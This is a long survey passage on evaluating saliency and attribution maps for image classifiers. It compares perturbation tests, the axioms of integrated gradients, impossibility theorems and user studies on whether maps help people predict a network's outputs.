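Nieradzik and colleagues found signs that the problem is serious. They tested 14 attribution methods on five networks and three image collections (ImageNet, photographs of pets, and chest X-rays), and included a map of random numbers as a check. The random map's average deletion score was 0.302, better than eight of the 14 methods, including Grad-CAM at 0.310. Scores varied widely between networks, but a test is hard to trust if it does not reliably rank random numbers last.

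One reply is to fill the holes more carefully. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) addresses information that leaks through the shape of the removed area. If a test blacks out all the pixels of a dog, a network could still recognise the dog from the shape of the hole. The paper's method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds some noise.

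Some of those neighbours may be missing too, so the method has to solve for all the missing pixels together. For example, if a row of four pixels has the values 100, unknown, unknown and 40, and each unknown value must be the average of the pixels on either side, the only solution is 80 and 60. Without the added noise, such a filled-in area could be recognisable because it is too smooth.

To check how well ROAD hides the gaps, the study trained a model to tell original pixels from replaced ones on CIFAR-10. This was much harder with ROAD than with a fixed replacement value. ROAD's results also agreed well with those of ROAR, a slower test that retrains the network on the altered images, so the study concludes that retraining is no longer necessary.

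Nieradzik and colleagues' reply is to change the pixels so little that the image hardly differs from the original. They borrow a technique for fooling networks, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every colour value by one step out of 255 in the direction that hurts the prediction most:

$$x^* = x + \frac{1}{255}\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which is high when the network gives the class a low probability. The test starts with the altered image $x^*$ and restores the original pixels, highest scores first. If the pixels with the highest scores are the important ones, the probability recovers quickly, so a larger area is better. The test skips any image on which the attack fails. A stronger attack succeeded more often but did not change the ranking of the methods.

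They compared their test with the usual ones on all 15 combinations of network and data set. As a second check, they added a map from an edge detector, which depends on the photograph but not on the network. They expected the random map to come last and the edge map second to last.

| Test | Random map last (of 15) | Edge map second to last (of 15) | Agreement between rankings (Kendall's τ) | Steps in the expected direction |
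|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 2 | 3 | 0.236 | 65% |
| Insertion into a black image | 11 | 4 | 0.353 | 67% |
| Insertion into a blurred image | 12 | 12 | 0.432 | 65% |
| Adversarial perturbation | 15 | 15 | 0.466 | 97% |

Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The lead over blurred insertion is small, because a τ of 0.466 means that two rankings agree on about 73 percent of pairs, compared with 72 percent for 0.432. Part of the agreement may come from the two check maps. If the rankings include them, as the count of 16 maps suggests, then always placing them last accounts for agreement on 29 of the 120 pairs. For the 14 real methods alone, τ would be only about 0.30.

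SmoothGrad came first in this test on all three collections and the raw gradient came second. But the design of the test probably favours gradients. For such a small change, the total increase in the loss is approximately

$$L(x^*) - L(x) \approx \frac{1}{255} \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

so restoring pixel $i$ undoes damage in proportion to the absolute gradient at that pixel. To this approximation, the raw gradient gives the best possible order by construction. The test also inherits the raw gradient's blind spot. In the earlier example of a network whose output stops rising at $x = 1$, a change of 1/255 at $x = 2$ has no effect, although removing the input altogether would take the output to zero. Nieradzik and colleagues therefore avoid strange images, but they measure sensitivity to tiny changes and not the effect of removing a feature.

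They also make a visual argument, using each test to choose among four noise levels for SmoothGrad on one image. Deletion selected the highest level, whose map had a visible grid pattern, while their own test selected the lowest, whose map they considered clearly the best. This shows that their test agrees with visual judgment, the standard that quantitative tests were supposed to replace.

### Scores that keep their order

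A perturbation curve depends on the order of the scores but not on their size. If we add the same positive constant to every pixel's score, the map shows some importance across the whole image, but the order and the curve don't change. Walker, Simon and colleagues proposed magnitude aligned scoring (MAS) as a remedy in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* (2024).

MAS starts with an ordinary insertion or deletion test. During insertion, it also tracks what share of the map's total score belongs to the pixels inserted so far. Walker and colleagues want a pixel's score to be proportional to its effect, so pixels with 60 percent of the total score should restore 60 percent of the output. After $k$ steps, the penalty is the gap

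$$\left| r_k - \frac{\sum_{i \le k} |a_i|}{\sum_i |a_i|} \right|$$

where $r_k$ is the output, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $a_i$ is the score of the pixels inserted at step $i$. MAS subtracts the area of this gap from the insertion score. For deletion, where lower is better, it adds the gap.

Suppose that inserting three regions one by one raises the output to 0.6, 0.9 and 1. A map that scores them 6, 3 and 1 has cumulative shares of 0.6, 0.9 and 1, which match the outputs, so MAS applies no penalty. Adding 10 to each score gives 16, 13 and 11, with cumulative shares of 0.4, 0.725 and 1. Ordinary insertion gives both maps the same score, but MAS penalizes the second for gaps of 0.2 and 0.175.

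In Walker and colleagues' warplane example, a noisy map from a variant of IG scored 0.992 on ordinary insertion, slightly higher than a much cleaner map from guided backpropagation, which suppresses negative gradients on the way back through the network. After a penalty of 0.183, the noisy map's final score was 0.809. The cleaner map's penalty was only 0.067, which left it with a higher final score of 0.908.

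MAS can penalise noise in a map without comparing neighbouring pixels, as smoothness measures do. A faint speck lowers the map's score if its share of the total attribution exceeds its effect on the output.

But requiring proportional scores is not always reasonable. In the dog example, the four parts play equivalent roles, so equal scores seem fair. The cumulative shares would be 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, while the output jumps from 0 to 1 when the second part of a pair is added. MAS would penalize the map for a jump that no single part caused. It is also awkward that guided backpropagation does so well. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024) note in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* that earlier work found this method partly reconstructs the image instead of explaining the prediction.

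Some other tests already use the size of the scores. Explanation infidelity, one of the criteria that Shanklin and colleagues analyse, subtracts a random perturbation $I$ from the image and checks whether the scores predict the change in output:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\left[\Big(\sum_i a_i I_i - \big[S_c(x) - S_c(x - I)\big]\Big)^2\right]$$

For a network that computes a weighted sum, the weights give an infidelity of zero, and adding a constant to them would generally increase it. Tomsett and colleagues tried a simpler test, which changes one pixel at a time and correlates the drop in output with the pixel's score. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation, so this test would not detect such a constant. The average correlation was close to zero for every method they tried.

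### Versions that disagree

A perturbation test requires many choices, such as the replacement colour, the size of the regions and the order of removal. These choices matter mainly if they change the ranking of methods and not only the scores. Tomsett and colleagues examined this with a small network that classified CIFAR-10 images with 86 percent accuracy. They compared four attribution methods and an edge detector on 10,000 test images, replacing up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each.

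When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the method that did best depended on the colours that replaced them. The gradient multiplied by the input did best with the average colour of the data set, while SHAP, which is based on Shapley values from game theory, did best with random colours. Removing the least relevant pixels first reversed the ranking, so that the edge detector and a method called deep Taylor decomposition did best and the gradient multiplied by the input came last.

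They suggest two causes for the reversal. The first is that edge-like maps give low scores to large areas of plain colour, and replacing those areas removes little that the network needs. Recolouring all the pixels along an edge to the same average value changes its contrast but leaves the edge in place, so these maps do badly when the test removes the most relevant pixels first. The second cause is negative scores, which SHAP and the gradient multiplied by the input both produce. The reversed test removes the most negative pixels first, and on images that the network classified with great confidence, this did more harm than removing random pixels.

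The tests were also inconsistent from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 if a test ranks the methods the same way on every image and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value for any version of the test was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. Using random replacement colours instead of the average colour lowered the 0.37 to 0.13.

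This objection applies more strongly to choosing a map for a single image than to comparing methods on average. A doctor with one scan cannot rely on a ranking that changes from scan to scan. But averages over 10,000 images had very narrow confidence intervals, so chance does not explain why the average rankings differed between versions. Tomsett and colleagues stress that they studied one network and one task, so their results show that perturbation tests can be unreliable but not that they always are.

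Walker and colleagues repeated the consistency check on ImageNet with the ResNet101 network. MAS raised α from 0.479 to 0.634 for insertion and from 0.378 to 0.678 for deletion. They used only three attribution methods, which they chose because the maps looked very different, so the comparison was easier than usual. On satellite images with the same network, α was only 0.158 for MAS insertion and 0.015 for ordinary insertion.

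Vandersmissen and Oramas found much more agreement between variants of one test. Using ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, they varied the replacement value and whether each step changed a single pixel or a 9-by-9 block. The rank correlations they report between variants were 0.78 to 0.95 for insertion and 0.87 to 0.97 for deletion.

The correlation between insertion and deletion scores was between −0.64 and −0.72, depending on the attribution method, and Vandersmissen and Oramas conclude that the two tests have opposite criteria for a good map. These figures are difficult to interpret because each correlation is across images within one method, so it partly reflects how confident the network is about each image. It is also unclear whether the signs were adjusted for the fact that a good map scores high on insertion but low on deletion. If they were not, a negative correlation would mean that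 the tests agree.

The average scores of the eight methods are easier to compare. Four of them are new here. Occlusion slides a blank patch over the image, RISE covers it with many random masks, AdaSISE takes its masks from inside the network, and TAME trains an extra component to produce the map. The numbers in brackets are ranks.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | ROAD (lower is better) |
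|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.642 (1) | 0.134 (6) | 0.170 (2) |
| AdaSISE | 0.635 (2) | 0.129 (5) | 0.166 (1) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.616 (3) | 0.169 (7) | 0.201 (4) |
| TAME | 0.611 (4) | 0.176 (8) | 0.206 (5) |
| LRP | 0.603 (5) | 0.071 (2) | 0.199 (3) |
| Occlusion | 0.501 (6) | 0.088 (3) | 0.238 (6) |
| IG | 0.500 (7) | 0.059 (1) | 0.292 (7) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.387 (8) | 0.101 (4) | 0.447 (8) |

The rank correlation between the insertion and deletion columns is −0.62, so here the two tests do tend to rank methods in opposite orders. ROAD is a modified deletion test, but its ranking has a correlation of −0.33 with deletion and 0.90 with insertion. This contradicts the paper's text, which says that gradient-based methods do well on ROAD.

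If the table is right, the way ROAD fills in removed pixels may explain the result. IG and SmoothGrad often mark scattered pixels, which ROAD can reconstruct from their neighbours, so removing them does little damage. Blurring the SmoothGrad maps, which gathers the high scores into patches, improved their ROAD score from 0.447 to 0.185. A related question is whether smooth maps have an unfair advantage in tests that remove whole regions.

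### How far the rankings agree

The studies disagree most clearly about SmoothGrad. Nieradzik and colleagues call it the best method currently available, based on their adversarial test. In Vandersmissen and Oramas's tests, it scores lowest of eight methods on both insertion and ROAD. The two studies use different networks and images, but the choice of test seems to matter more. When Nieradzik and colleagues test with blurred insertion, SmoothGrad comes 12th of the 14 real methods and Grad-CAM comes second.

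In both studies, Grad-CAM does better than IG and SmoothGrad on insertion but worse than both on deletion. So the results for a given kind of test carry over between studies to some extent, but the tests together don't give a single ranking of methods.

Shanklin and colleagues do not expect further research to produce one. They distinguish errors in measuring an agreed quantity, which better tests could reduce, from differences over which quantity to measure. They think most disagreement about faithfulness is of the second kind, so the choice of test should depend on what the explanation is for. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must state the principal reasons. They examine a procedure from researchers at Wells Fargo that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and names the factors that contribute most to the difference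 in score. The law and the purpose of the notice justify some of the procedure's choices but leave others open.

Photographs rarely come with rules of this kind, but users can still choose a test based on what they want to know. Deletion tests whether a network would still output "dog" without the collar, and insertion tests whether the collar alone would be enough.

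## The case for axioms

A bad score in a perturbation test may come from the altered image, from the network or from the map itself. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could not think of an experiment that separated these explanations. They therefore started from axioms, properties they think every attribution should have, and looked for a method that satisfies them.

They also objected to scoring a map by how well it matches the object, as Nieradzik and colleagues did later. On a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, IG gave high scores to the leaf as well as the butterfly, and the leaf may have contributed to the prediction.

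The argument works best against a single bad score. When two maps of one network go through the same test, a fault in the network affects both, so it is less likely to explain why one does better. The altered images remain a problem, because the test removes different pixels for each map. Researchers can look for this problem by including a map of random numbers, as Nieradzik and colleagues did, but if that shows the test is bad, they still need a better one.

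Sarpong and Commey point out that an axiomatic statement such as "IG satisfies completeness" is a theorem about the method. It holds for every network and data set, while a ranking from a perturbation test may change with either.

### The axioms

Let $A_i(x, x', F)$ be the score of feature $i$ when the network computes the function $F$, the input is $x$ and the baseline is $x'$. Sundararajan and colleagues use these five axioms:

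| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If $x$ and $x'$ differ only in feature $i$, and $F(x) \neq F(x')$, then $A_i \neq 0$ |
| Dummy | If $F$ does not depend on feature $i$, then $A_i = 0$ |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input have the same scores |
| Linearity | The scores for $aF + bG$ are $a$ times the scores for $F$ plus $b$ times the scores for $G$ |
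| Completeness | $\sum_i A_i = F(x) - F(x')$ |

The raw gradient fails sensitivity, as the earlier example of $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$ showed. IG gives the input a score of 1 there, and any complete method must do the same, because $x$ is the only feature and the whole change in output must be attributed to it.

SmoothGrad hardly improves on the raw gradient in this example. The derivative is 1 below $x = 1$ and 0 above it, so a noisy copy of the input contributes to the score only if it falls below 1. With noise set to 20 percent of the range from 0 to 2 ($\sigma = 0.4$), only 0.6 percent of copies do. The expected score is 0.006, and with 50 copies the computed score is exactly zero about 73 percent of the time.

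LRP and a related method, DeepLIFT, avoid flat regions by using differences between the network's activations and a reference instead of derivatives. But the chain rule, which lets us multiply derivatives layer by layer, does not hold for differences in general. The scores can therefore depend on how a network divides its calculation into layers, which violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a defect because training can produce different parameters for the same function, and which ones it produces may depend only on the random starting point.

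This axiom is more debatable than the others. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness by the process that produced the output. Two networks can reach the same outputs by different processes, so someone who wants to understand the process might expect the explanations to differ. LRP fails the axiom but still came second of eight methods on deletion in the comparison by Vandersmissen and Oramas.

Linearity means, for example, that if a system averages the outputs of two networks, its map is the average of their maps. Completeness matters most when people use the output as a number, not just to choose a label. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates insurance premiums. If its estimate for a customer is 300 dollars higher than for the baseline customer, complete scores add up to exactly 300 dollars.

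### How smoothing affects the axioms

None of the five axioms refers to which pixels are next to each other. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) tabulates 11 assumptions that researchers can combine to single out IG, and none of those refers to it either. If we shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way and rewired the network to match, the scores would move with their pixels and every axiom would still hold, but the spatial smoothness of the map could change completely.

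In some cases the axioms rule out a smooth map. One example is the earlier toy network, which computes $x_1 + x_3$ from four pixels, applied to an image whose pixels all equal 1, with a black baseline. For the term $x_1$, the dummy axiom gives the other three pixels zero, so completeness gives the first pixel the whole change of 1. For the term $x_3$, the third pixel gets 1 in the same way. By linearity the full map must be (1, 0, 1, 0), in which every pixel differs from its neighbours by the full range of the map.

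The axioms do not guarantee stability either. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that IG scores for a network with ReLU units can change arbitrarily fast relative to the input. The rate is limited if the network function is smooth enough. If no derivative exceeds $M$, the gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$, and pixel values run from 0 to 1, a pixel's score changes at most $M + L/2$ times as much as the input.

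Smoothing a map can also break an axiom that the original map satisfied. The simplest way to smooth is to blur the finished map. Suppose a network computes $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The IG map is (1, 0). Blurring this map by replacing each score with the average of the two gives (0.5, 0.5), which is perfectly smooth and still adds up to 1. But half the credit now goes to an input that the network ignores, which violates the dummy axiom.

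Blurring can also remove credit from inputs the network uses. For $F = x_1 - x_2$, the IG map at the same input is (1, −1), and blurring it gives (0, 0). Both maps sum to zero, so the blurred map still satisfies completeness despite the loss.

Repeatedly blurring an attribution map brings it closer to the uniform map, which gives every pixel an equal share of the change in output. The uniform map satisfies completeness, linearity and implementation invariance for any network, but it violates the dummy axiom if the network ignores even one pixel. Without the dummy axiom, the other three would therefore allow a map that contains no information about which pixels matter.

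SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, averages each pixel's derivative separately over noisy copies of the image. If the network's output does not depend on a pixel, that pixel's derivative is zero in every copy, and so is the average. SmoothGrad therefore satisfies the dummy axiom. It also satisfies linearity, because averaging is a linear operation. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn list it among the methods that satisfy implementation invariance.

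Neither the raw gradient nor the average gradient over noisy copies of the input satisfies completeness, which requires attributions to sum to the change in output from the baseline. For $F(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$ with baseline 0, the output changes by 9. The raw gradient is 6, and the average is also 6 because positive and negative noise cancel out.

We can apply the same averaging to IG, which is complete to begin with. In each noisy copy the scores add up to $F(x + \varepsilon) - F(x')$, so after averaging over the noise they add up to

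$$\sum_i \hat{A}_i = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[F(x + \varepsilon)\big] - F(x')$$

This total is the mean noisy output minus the baseline output. For $F(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$ and noise with $\sigma = 1$, it is $9 + 1 = 10$, although the network's output changed by only 9. On a photograph the total would often be too small, because noise tends to make a network less confident. If the clean photograph scores 0.9, the noisy copies average 0.6 and the black baseline scores 0, the map sums to 0.6 and leaves a third of the output unexplained.

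Averaging over baselines does less harm. Lundstrom and colleagues state a version of completeness for this case, in which the scores add up to $F(x) - \mathbb{E}[F(X')]$, where $X'$ is a random baseline and $F(x)$ is still the output for the actual photograph. This version covers expected gradients, the method that Erion and colleagues used in training.

SmoothTaylor is a harder case. Goh and colleagues write that it "loosely" satisfies completeness. Their noisy copies should have nearly the same output as the original image, so the quantity that the scores divide up is close to zero. For a network that computes a weighted sum, the score of feature $i$ is its weight times the average of $-\varepsilon_i$. The noise has a mean of zero, so every feature has an expected score of zero, however large its weight. More generally, for Gaussian noise and a function with second derivatives, the expected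 score is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\varepsilon_i\, \frac{\partial F(x+\varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right] = -\sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial^2 F(x+\varepsilon)}{\partial x_i^2}\right]$$

so it depends on how the function curves and not on how steep it is. Deep networks do curve, or at least bend, and SmoothTaylor did well in Goh and colleagues' own tests on them. But few people would accept a method that gives zero to every input of a weighted sum, and a test on photographs would not expose this.

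Changing the path can also reduce noise. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) is based on the idea that noise accumulates along the straight path, so it uses a path that depends on the network instead. Each path still leads from the baseline to the input, so the scores remain complete, and an ignored pixel still gets zero. But the method no longer satisfies linearity, because the network $F + G$ may have a different path from $F$ or $G$ alone, so its scores need not be the sum of theirs.

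| Method | Dummy | Completeness | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IG, blurred afterwards | No | Yes | Yes |
| SmoothGrad on raw gradients | Yes | No | Yes |
| SmoothGrad on IG | Yes | No | Yes |
| SmoothTaylor | Yes | No | Yes |
| Guided IG | Yes | Yes | No |

The table assumes that the blur keeps the total constant and that the scores keep their signs. Many displays show absolute values, which break completeness even for plain IG. For example, the map (1, −1) correctly sums to 0, but its absolute values sum to 2.

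Smoothing also does not repair a fault in the underlying method. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) proposes a further requirement, that a map should not change if we add a constant to every input and the network subtracts it. Gradient times input fails this requirement. For $F(x) = 2x$ at $x = 1$ it gives 2, while for the equivalent network $2(u - 1)$ at $u = 2$ it gives 4. Averaging over noisy copies leaves the expected scores at 2 and 4. This matches the paper's finding that SmoothGrad has the same problem as the method it averages.

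### More than one method satisfies the axioms

If only one method satisfied the axioms, there would be no need to compare maps. Sundararajan and colleagues came close to claiming this for IG. They argued that path methods, which accumulate gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, are the only methods that satisfy the dummy axiom, implementation invariance, linearity and completeness. They then added symmetry, which requires two features to have equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline. According to their proof, the straight path of IG is the only single path that guarantees this.

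Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that averages over several paths can satisfy the same axioms as integrated gradients (IG). The best-known example is the Shapley value, which switches the features from baseline to input one at a time, records each change in output, and averages over all possible orders. Take $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). IG gives $x_1$ the whole change of 1, because $x_1$ is always the smaller value along the straight path. The Shapley value gives each feature ½, because the output changes only when the second feature is switched, and each feature is second in half the orders. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective.

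The axioms leave even more freedom in the choice of baseline. Suppose a network's output is the brightness of one pixel, whose value is 0.2. The pixel's score is 0.2 with a black baseline and −0.8 with a white one. Both maps satisfy every axiom, but the pixel raises the output in one and lowers it in the other. A researcher could reasonably use a further criterion, such as smoothness, to choose among such maps, but the axioms don't support that criterion.

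The original proofs also had gaps. The result about path methods came from economics, where it concerns how to divide the cost of a shared project. Lundstrom and colleagues noticed that it assumes more demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as well as rise, so its attribution scores must be allowed to be negative, which allows methods that the economic result excludes.

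A path that doubles back shows what can go wrong. Let $F = x_1 x_2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), and let the path travel once around the unit square before it arrives:

$$(0,0) \to (1,0) \to (1,1) \to (0,1) \to (0,0) \to (1,0) \to (1,1)$$

The output changes on only three of these six steps. It rises by 1 both times $x_2$ goes up while $x_1 = 1$, and falls by 1 when $x_1$ goes down while $x_2 = 1$. The scores are therefore −1 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$, which add up to the correct total of 1. The method is also linear and implementation invariant, and it gives ignored inputs a score of zero. But it gives $x_1$ a negative score, even though raising $x_1$ never lowers the output. IG gives both features ½.

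Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the result by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no feature have a negative score if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom are exactly those that average attributions over paths on which no feature reverses direction. The proof covers differentiable functions, and a further theorem extends it to many networks with ReLU units. The repaired theorem excludes the odd path above, but it does not select a single method, because IG and the Shapley value both satisfy the axioms.

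The symmetry argument also had a gap. In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021), Lerma and Lucas found paths besides the straight line that preserve symmetry. These follow the straight line wherever the symmetry axiom applies and a different route elsewhere. Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and would keep using straight lines unless there is a justification for another path.

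Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap by requiring that scores not depend on units. Converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius in the input, the baseline and the model should leave its score unchanged. Among methods that use a single path along which no feature reverses direction, only IG satisfies both this requirement and symmetry. They also prove that IG is unique under several other sets of axioms, but some of those axioms are less obviously desirable. One requires scores to be proportional to the inputs whenever the output depends only on their sum, which they admit makes more sense for dividing costs.

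They conclude that there is probably no single best attribution method. The stronger axioms indicate where IG is suitable, and other properties may favour another method elsewhere. This weakens the claim that everyone should use IG, but axioms can still be used to reject a method. Blurring, for example, gives credit to pixels the model ignores, however many other methods avoid this.

### Scores that satisfy the axioms but mislead

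The axioms concern the function the network computes, not the data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* argues that many popular methods, including IG and Shapley values, therefore give importance to features that have no statistical association with the prediction target. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise, and a second records only the noise, which is unrelated to the signal. A good model recovers the signal by subtracting the second reading from the first. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 2, the readings are 3 and 2, and IG with a baseline of zero gives them scores of 3 and −2.

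The second sensor alone carries no information about the signal, so a scientist would be wrong to take its score as evidence that the two are linked. But the model uses the second sensor, and a faithful map has to show that. The article's objection is therefore serious for people who use maps to learn about the world, but much less serious for people who want to know what the model did.

A theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues challenges the axioms even for questions about the network. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves that complete and linear methods, such as IG and SHAP, can fail to beat random guessing when people use them to infer how a model behaves.

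The theorem also requires the class of possible models to be moderately rich. Functions with enough linear pieces are sufficient, and neural networks easily meet this condition. The question must concern the model's behaviour close to the input, and the baseline must not be confined to that neighbourhood. Under these conditions, no rule that uses the scores to answer a yes-or-no question about the model can guarantee better results than random guessing. This means that the worst-case probability of a correct answer when the truth is "yes", plus the worst-case probability when it is "no", is at most 1, which is the sum for a coin toss.

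We can see why with a single feature, whose baseline is 0 and input is 1. Let $f(x) = x$, and let $g$ climb from 0 to 1.5 at $x = 0.75$ and then fall with a slope of −2, so that it also equals 1 at $x = 1$. Completeness fixes the score at 1 for both functions, even though a slightly larger input would raise $f$ and lower $g$. If a model with more features is a sum of separate functions of each feature, linearity lets us repeat the argument for each one.

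Averaging IG over noisy inputs does not distinguish the two functions in this example. As long as the noise is symmetric and stays within 0.25 of the input, the average output and the score are both still 1 for each function. The raw gradient distinguishes them, with values of 1 and −2, and so does SmoothGrad with the same small noise. Neither method is complete, which is an advantage for this question because the theorem covers only complete methods.

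That does not make SmoothGrad a reliable solution. Bilodeau and colleagues included it in their experiments, where every method performed close to chance on images. The theorem concerns the worst case over a class of models, so it doesn't prove that IG is uninformative about any particular trained network.

Other researchers have proved related results from different assumptions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem already arises for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. For example, take the product $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1). Setting either feature to zero lowers the output by 1, and so does setting both to zero. No pair of additive scores can predict all three effects, because each score would have to be 1 and their sum would also have to be 1. The paper's positive result is for scores assigned to groups of features, so here the pair as a whole can have a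 score of 1. A group score would also suit the earlier dog detector, which needed ears and a muzzle together.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when several models fit the data equally well but differ in how they use two features that carry almost the same information. One model may rely more on the first feature and another on the second. A faithful ranking must follow each model, so its order changes, while a stable ranking must keep the same order across models. A complete ranking must order every pair of features, so it cannot leave the two tied. The result has less bearing on the choice between a smooth and a rough map of one fixed network, because it concerns stability across models.

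Sarpong and Commey draw a moderate conclusion from this literature. They think it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting maps is correct, because this amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. They propose a ten-item checklist so that studies report choices such as the baseline and the path along with the map. They also cite Bilodeau and colleagues as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. This claim goes further than the theorem above, which allows a method to be both complete and linear and shows what users may be unable to learn from such a method.

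Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first defining what the user needs to find out, then running the model repeatedly to test it. In the example with one feature, three runs of each model are enough to show that $f$ rises and $g$ falls near an input of 1. At inputs of 0.9, 1 and 1.1, $f$ gives 0.9, 1 and 1.1, while $g$ gives 1.2, 1 and 0.8. Doing this for each of the 50,176 pixels in a photograph would be slow, but a doctor who wants to know whether one shadow on a scan affected a diagnosis needs to vary only that shadow.

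## The case for judging maps by what people can do with them

Bilodeau and colleagues advise starting from what the user needs to find out, which suggests that maps can also be judged by how well they help the people who use them. If a doctor uses a map to decide whether to trust a diagnosis, a good map leads to better decisions. Researchers can test this by giving some doctors the map and others only the scan.

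*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) argues that an explanation can be perfectly faithful but useless to a person, like a complete list of a network's parameters, or easy to grasp but wrong, as a very simple account might be. People should do badly on a task after seeing either kind of explanation, so their performance reflects both faithfulness and legibility.

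### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation. At the most demanding level, the intended users do the real task, such as radiologists diagnosing patients. At the middle level, people who need not be experts do a simplified version of the task. At the least demanding level, nobody takes part, and researchers compute a proxy, a number they expect to reflect how useful the explanation is.

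Average total variation and the area under a perturbation curve are both proxies, so they need support from studies with people. For smoothness, this would mean evidence that people do better with smoother maps.

How well people do with a map is also separate from how much they like it. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) found that people did better with one of three kinds of map but trusted all three about equally.

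### Learning to predict the network

Colin and colleagues consider a person to understand a network if they can predict its output. In each of three rounds, their participants studied five images, each with the network's answer and a map, then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without seeing any maps. Hiding the maps matters because a map could give away the answer without teaching anything about the network, for example by always highlighting the left side for one class.

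Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and, after screening, analysed data from about 240 in each of three scenarios, or roughly 30 per group. Each participant saw at most one kind of map. One comparison group saw no maps, and another saw maps that marked whatever stands out in a photograph and did not depend on the network.

In the first scenario, the network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it distinguished two plant families with similarly shaped leaves, apparently by fine details such as the veins. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which the network often confused. In the first and third scenarios, half the images were ones the network got wrong, so a person who always named the right animal would score 50 percent.

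The table gives each group's accuracy relative to the group without maps, so 1 means no benefit.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| IG | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Raw gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

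Some of these gains are large. Averaged over the three rounds, people correctly predicted the husky-or-wolf network's output 62 percent of the time without maps and 82 percent of the time after studying Grad-CAM maps. On the leaves, their accuracy rose from 75 to 85 percent with either SmoothGrad or the raw gradient, but no map helped on the foxes.

Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method because it was the only one that did significantly better than no maps in both of the first two scenarios. But Grad-CAM had a higher average benefit over those two scenarios, at 1.22 against SmoothGrad's 1.17.

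An earlier study, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), found a smaller benefit. In it, 64 people predicted whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they all saw 12 similar images with the network's results, and half also saw LRP maps of those images. Participants with maps were right 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.1 percent for the others (p = 0.045). Both figures are low, since guessing between two answers would be right about half the time.

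### Coarse and fine features

The raw gradient tied for last place on the huskies and wolves but for first place on the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that the reason is the size of the features each network used. The background of a photograph is a large area, and because the raw gradient can jump from one pixel to the next, its map may break a patch of snow into many specks. A reader then can't tell whether the network used the snow as a whole or some complicated combination of small details. SmoothGrad maps reduce this problem, and people who studied them predicted the network's answers correctly 74 percent of the time, against 66 percent for the raw gradient.

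The veins and edges of a leaf are fine features, so the raw gradient's map didn't look noisy and smoothing could do little to improve it. The maps from Grad-CAM and occlusion were too coarse to pick out a vein. Occlusion covered a patch one tenth of the image's size at a time. People who studied the occlusion maps scored 79 percent in the first round, compared with 83 percent for those who studied the raw gradient's. In the second round, the occlusion group improved to 86 percent.

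If this explanation is right, no fixed amount of smoothness is best for every network. A reader would want a smooth map for a network that uses the background and a detailed one for a network that uses veins. But readers usually want a map because they don't know which features the network uses. Always choosing the smoother map in effect assumes that those features are large.

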